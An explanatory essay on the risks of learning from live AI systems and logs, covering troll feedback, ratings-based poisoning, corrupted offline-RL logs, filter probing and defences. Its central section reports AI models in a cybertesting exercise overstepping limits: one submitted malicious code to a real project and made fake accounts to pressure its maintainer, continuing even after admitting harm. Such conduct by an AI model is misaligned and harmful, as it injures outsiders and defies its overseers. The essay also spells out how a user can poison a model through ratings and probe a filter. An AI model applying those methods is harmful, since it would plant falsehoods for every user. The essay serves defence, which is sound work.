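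Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public in 2022 to collect conversations and feedback. As it expected, some users were "trolls", who might praise a toxic reply or mark a harmless one as offensive. Meta's researchers compared ways of learning from the helpful users while ignoring the trolls. Methods that judged each user over several messages generally worked better than those that judged each message separately.

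For example, suppose a helpful user mislabels 10% of replies by accident and a troll mislabels 80% on purpose. A single wrong label could easily come from either. But if the developer checks five labels from each user and drops anyone who got at least four wrong, this removes about 74% of trolls and only 0.05% of helpful users. The rule fails against a troll who labels honestly most of the time, or who opens a new account every few messages.

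### Poisoning through ratings

Many chat products let users mark an answer with a thumbs up or down, and providers train later versions on those ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single user with no special access can use them to plant false beliefs in a model for everyone. Ratings carry this risk even though they look safer to train on than users' own words, since the user cannot write the answer and one person's ratings should be lost among everybody else's.

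The attacker needs the model to produce the false statement so that he can reward it. He therefore asks it to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and rates the false one up and the true one down. An even choice suits him best. Suppose the model gives the false statement with probability p. In a simple model with two possible answers, the average effect of each rated attempt is proportional to

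p(1 − p).

The effect of each attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives the false answer. If p is close to 0, the false answer hardly ever appears, and if p is close to 1, the model has little left to learn. The product is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so asking the model to pick an answer by coin toss makes each attempt roughly 25 times as effective as it would be at 1%. Training then carries the preference for the false answer over to ordinary questions on the same subject that don't offer a choice.

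Hillel and colleagues first measured how much damage this kind of training could do if the attacker could write examples directly into the data. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, a small open model chose the invented fact in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. Those figures are an upper limit for an attacker who can only submit prompts and ratings. Even with that limited access, the team got the model to repeat invented facts and false financial news and to write insecure code, using hundreds of interactions.

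These experiments used models with about seven billion parameters and a training process that the team had built itself. A large provider gets many more honest ratings and presumably filters them. But Hillel and colleagues point to recent evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data, so the honest ratings may not dilute the attack. UK AISI studied poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025 and likewise concluded that it may be easier than previously believed.

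### Clean logs that somebody has altered

Avoiding live attacks does not remove the risk of poisoning. SAFER, RORL and the other methods that learn from normal operation all rely on the log being genuine. But many people handle these logs, and developers who cannot afford to collect their own often use public ones, which anyone can contribute to.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on what any method can do about this. They let an adversary alter a fixed share of the records in a log. For a standard class of problems, in which a list of features describes each state and action, the worst-case loss is at least proportional to

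(corrupted share) × (number of features).

No algorithm can avoid this loss, even if the adversary changes only the rewards and leaves every state and action as it was.

Suppose a delivery robot can take any of 20 routes, and its log holds 2,000 runs, 100 for each route. An adversary who may alter 1% of the log can change 20 records, all of them about one route. If that route succeeded 60 times in 100, changing 20 failures into successes makes it look 80% reliable. The best route succeeds 70% of the time, so a robot that relies on the log will now take the worse route on every run and permanently succeed 60% of the time instead of 70%. With 40 routes and 50 runs of each, the same 20 records would make up 40% of the evidence about one route instead of 20%. More features therefore give the adversary more targets, each with fewer records behind it.

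Ordinary prediction does not have this problem. If the task were to predict the success rate of routes drawn evenly from the log, an error of 20 points on one route in 20 would add one point to the average error, however many routes there were. A controller does worse because it chooses the routes that look best, and those are the routes for which the adversary planted false records.

Zhang and colleagues also give algorithms that come close to the limit. But when the log covers only part of what the robot might do, the algorithm needs the corrupted fraction of the log as an input, and they prove that no method can adapt to an unknown fraction. An owner who only suspects tampering would have to guess it, and the policy will be overcautious if the guess is too high and vulnerable if it is too low.

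A later attack suggests that altering a small share of the data is enough in practice. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025), the attacker slightly alters the rarest sequences of behaviour in a log so that they no longer appear in the training data. Altering 1% of the data by 5% in magnitude cut the trained agent's performance by 90%. An attacker who could see only 1% of the log achieved 86% of the effect of one who could see all of it, and existing detection methods missed the changes.

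The attack works because gaps in coverage multiply over time. If the policy takes each action in a sequence at most twice as often as it appears in the log, it may follow a whole ten-step sequence up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as often. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of the policy's value estimates that grows at the same rate. In a walking robot's log, the rare sequences would probably include the stumbles and recoveries that a controller needs to cope with a weak motor.

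### What attackers learn from the responses

An attacker learns something from every answer a live system gives, even a refusal. Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores above some threshold, and an attacker has 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from harmless to explicit. If he tries the middle version and then keeps halving the remaining range, he needs at most ten attempts to find the most explicit version that passes. Real filters are less orderly, but automation makes long searches practical. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which UK AISI introduced in February 2026, automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

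Inviting people to attack a system usually reveals more about it than normal use does, because participants want feedback like the grader's in Anthropic's demonstration. A copy of the system can give the same feedback, but the owner can fix any weaknesses the attacks expose before releasing the public product.

Quick retraining also leaks information. If a jailbreak stops working two days after its first use, the attacker knows the provider noticed it. He can then try small variations to find out whether the provider fixed the weakness or only blocked the original wording.

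### Harm to outsiders

Testing can also harm people unconnected to the system. In July 2026 UK AISI was measuring how well AI models could break into computer networks. The models had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that models took against real people and organizations in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

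In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. It then stopped all the runs within an hour.

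Although the test was not an attempt to collect attacks on a live AI system, it matters here because the recommended alternative, attacking a copy, increasingly relies on AI agents as attackers. These agents are designed to be persistent, and a copy protects outsiders only if nothing can get out of it. AISI stresses that it had deliberately left internet access open, so the models did not break out of their enclosure. In some runs, a faulty set-up contributed to the misbehaviour by making the task look impossible by permitted means, but models also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were complete.

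Telling the attacking model clearly who is out of bounds may not be enough to protect them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated responses, so that no action could reach anyone. They edited the model's own summary of its work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. But it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. When they added a section telling it outright not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

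Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues judged clearly invalid. Other models did this less often, and five more of the seven tested frequently attacked after admitting that it would do harm. Only Opus 5.5 did not attack, but that may be partly because it suspected a test. The instruction might have carried more weight in the user's own prompt than in the summary where it appeared. Even so, a rule that fails 12% of the time cannot replace a closed network.

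An owner can also wrongly believe that the network is closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' real systems. A partner company had built the tests, and the models had been told that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found no others as serious. In *Scientific American*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared these cases with similar ones at OpenAI and Meta. He said the causes differed, but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

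### Precautions and what they cost

A decoy lets a defender watch real attackers without exposing real users. The provider sends suspicious conversations to an isolated copy of the system with invented accounts and data, which security engineers call a honeypot, and records what happens there. Because attacks are rare, most of the diverted conversations can come from ordinary users. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everything else. Out of a million conversations, the decoy receives 90 attackers and about 1,000 ordinary users, who get worse service without knowing why. It also never receives the attacks that the detector misses, which would have been more useful. A skilled attacker may notice that the accounts are fake and feed the decoy misleading attempts.

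Holding new records for a period such as a month before training on them protects the training data, because the provider has time to spot a coordinated campaign and attackers find it harder to work out which of their attempts had an effect. However, the delay also leaves known weaknesses open. The provider can limit the damage by using a simple rule to block the dangerous request immediately, while the examples wait for review. Such rules tend to be crude, so they will block some harmless requests until the retrained model replaces them.

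Learning only from trusted contributors, such as paid testers or long-standing customers, keeps out most trolls. But trusted people are the least likely to behave like criminals, so this also loses much of the benefit of using the live system. A milder measure is to cap the number of ratings each account can contribute. With a cap of five per training run, an attacker who wants to place 200 ratings needs 40 accounts. A criminal group could easily afford that, though a lone troll would find it a nuisance.

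Filtering removes records that look wrong, but a new attack also looks wrong, so a strict filter discards the attacks the defender hoped to find, while a lenient one lets poisoned records through. Poisoned records can also look normal. In the ratings attack, every record is a real answer with a real user's rating, and Zhou and colleagues' changes to control logs were too small for existing detectors to catch. Using the filter to sort records for human review is safer than using it alone to select what the model learns from, though reviewers cost money and have to read other people's conversations.

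A protected test set can catch poison that has got through, provided that no user can add to it and nobody trains on it. But a developer who checks only a general knowledge score could still release a poisoned model. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment with direct access to the data, the model scored 63.2% on a general knowledge test before the poisoning and 62.9% afterwards, although the model had come to accept almost every planted falsehood. Comparing the old and new versions on thousands of specific questions, and examining every answer that changed, is more likely to expose a planted fact. This takes longer, and the questions must be replaced regularly as the world and the attacks change.

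If all this fails, the owner can return to an earlier version. This requires a stored copy of each version, and a record of the data that went into it so that the owner can retrain without the bad batch. Rollback can't undo harm that has already happened. People had already seen Tay's posts by the time Microsoft withdrew it. Rollback also brings back any weaknesses that the newer version had fixed, and attackers may know about them by then.

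### A procedure, applied to a vehicle and a chat model

These risks suggest an order in which to decide:

1. Ask whether a copy, a simulator or a closed track could answer the question. If so, stay off the live system.
2. If not, write down what only the live system can show. Usually this is which attacks people attempt and how often.
3. Ask what one successful attack could do. If it could injure somebody, reach outsiders or release dangerous information, do not provoke or invite attacks on the live system. Record only those that arrive anyway.
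4. Find out who can influence the records, and treat those records as possible poison.
5. Reproduce the attack on a copy and train there, on variations of it together with failed attempts and plenty of ordinary data.
6. Release the result only after it has passed the protected tests, to a few users first, with the previous version ready.

Suppose a carmaker's vehicles report a sign that the camera reads as a limit of 80 km/h on a road where the map shows 50. The company could have learned that this altered sign exists only from its live fleet. To find out whether the sign fools the camera reliably, and at what distance, the company photographs it and tests a copy on a closed track. It does not ask the public to experiment with other altered signs, because one success could kill somebody. In the meantime, the cars can obey the lower of the two limits, which makes some trips slower where the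 map is out of date.

The company needs to check the reports because anyone can print a sign and put it up. If the cars learned automatically from every disagreement between map and camera, a prankster could teach them to ignore real signs. An employee or the road authority should confirm what the sign ought to say before the company adds it to the training data. The company then trains on many variations of the altered sign and on ordinary signs of the same type, tests the new sign reader on the track, and installs it on a small part of the fleet.

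A chat provider has more freedom to collect attacks from its live system, because most successful jailbreaks do not injure anyone immediately. It could reasonably invite the public to try to make its live model write rude limericks. For weapons questions, it should run the bounty on a copy of the model and use the live product only to learn which methods people are already trying. The filter's records leave out attacks that got past it, so the provider also needs user reports and a random sample of conversations to review, with strict limits on who may read the sample.

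Suppose the review turns up a new jailbreak in 30 conversations. The provider blocks that pattern at once, sets the records aside, and has testers reproduce the method on a copy of the system with different questions. It adds the testers' versions to the training set, including the ones that failed, along with harmless requests that look similar. The provider handles ratings separately. It caps each account's ratings, waits a month before using them, and does not use them to decide questions of fact. Before release, it compares the old and new models' answers on its protected questions. If any factual answers have changed unintentionally, it leaves out that month's ratings, retrains, and keeps the temporary block in place until the new version passes.
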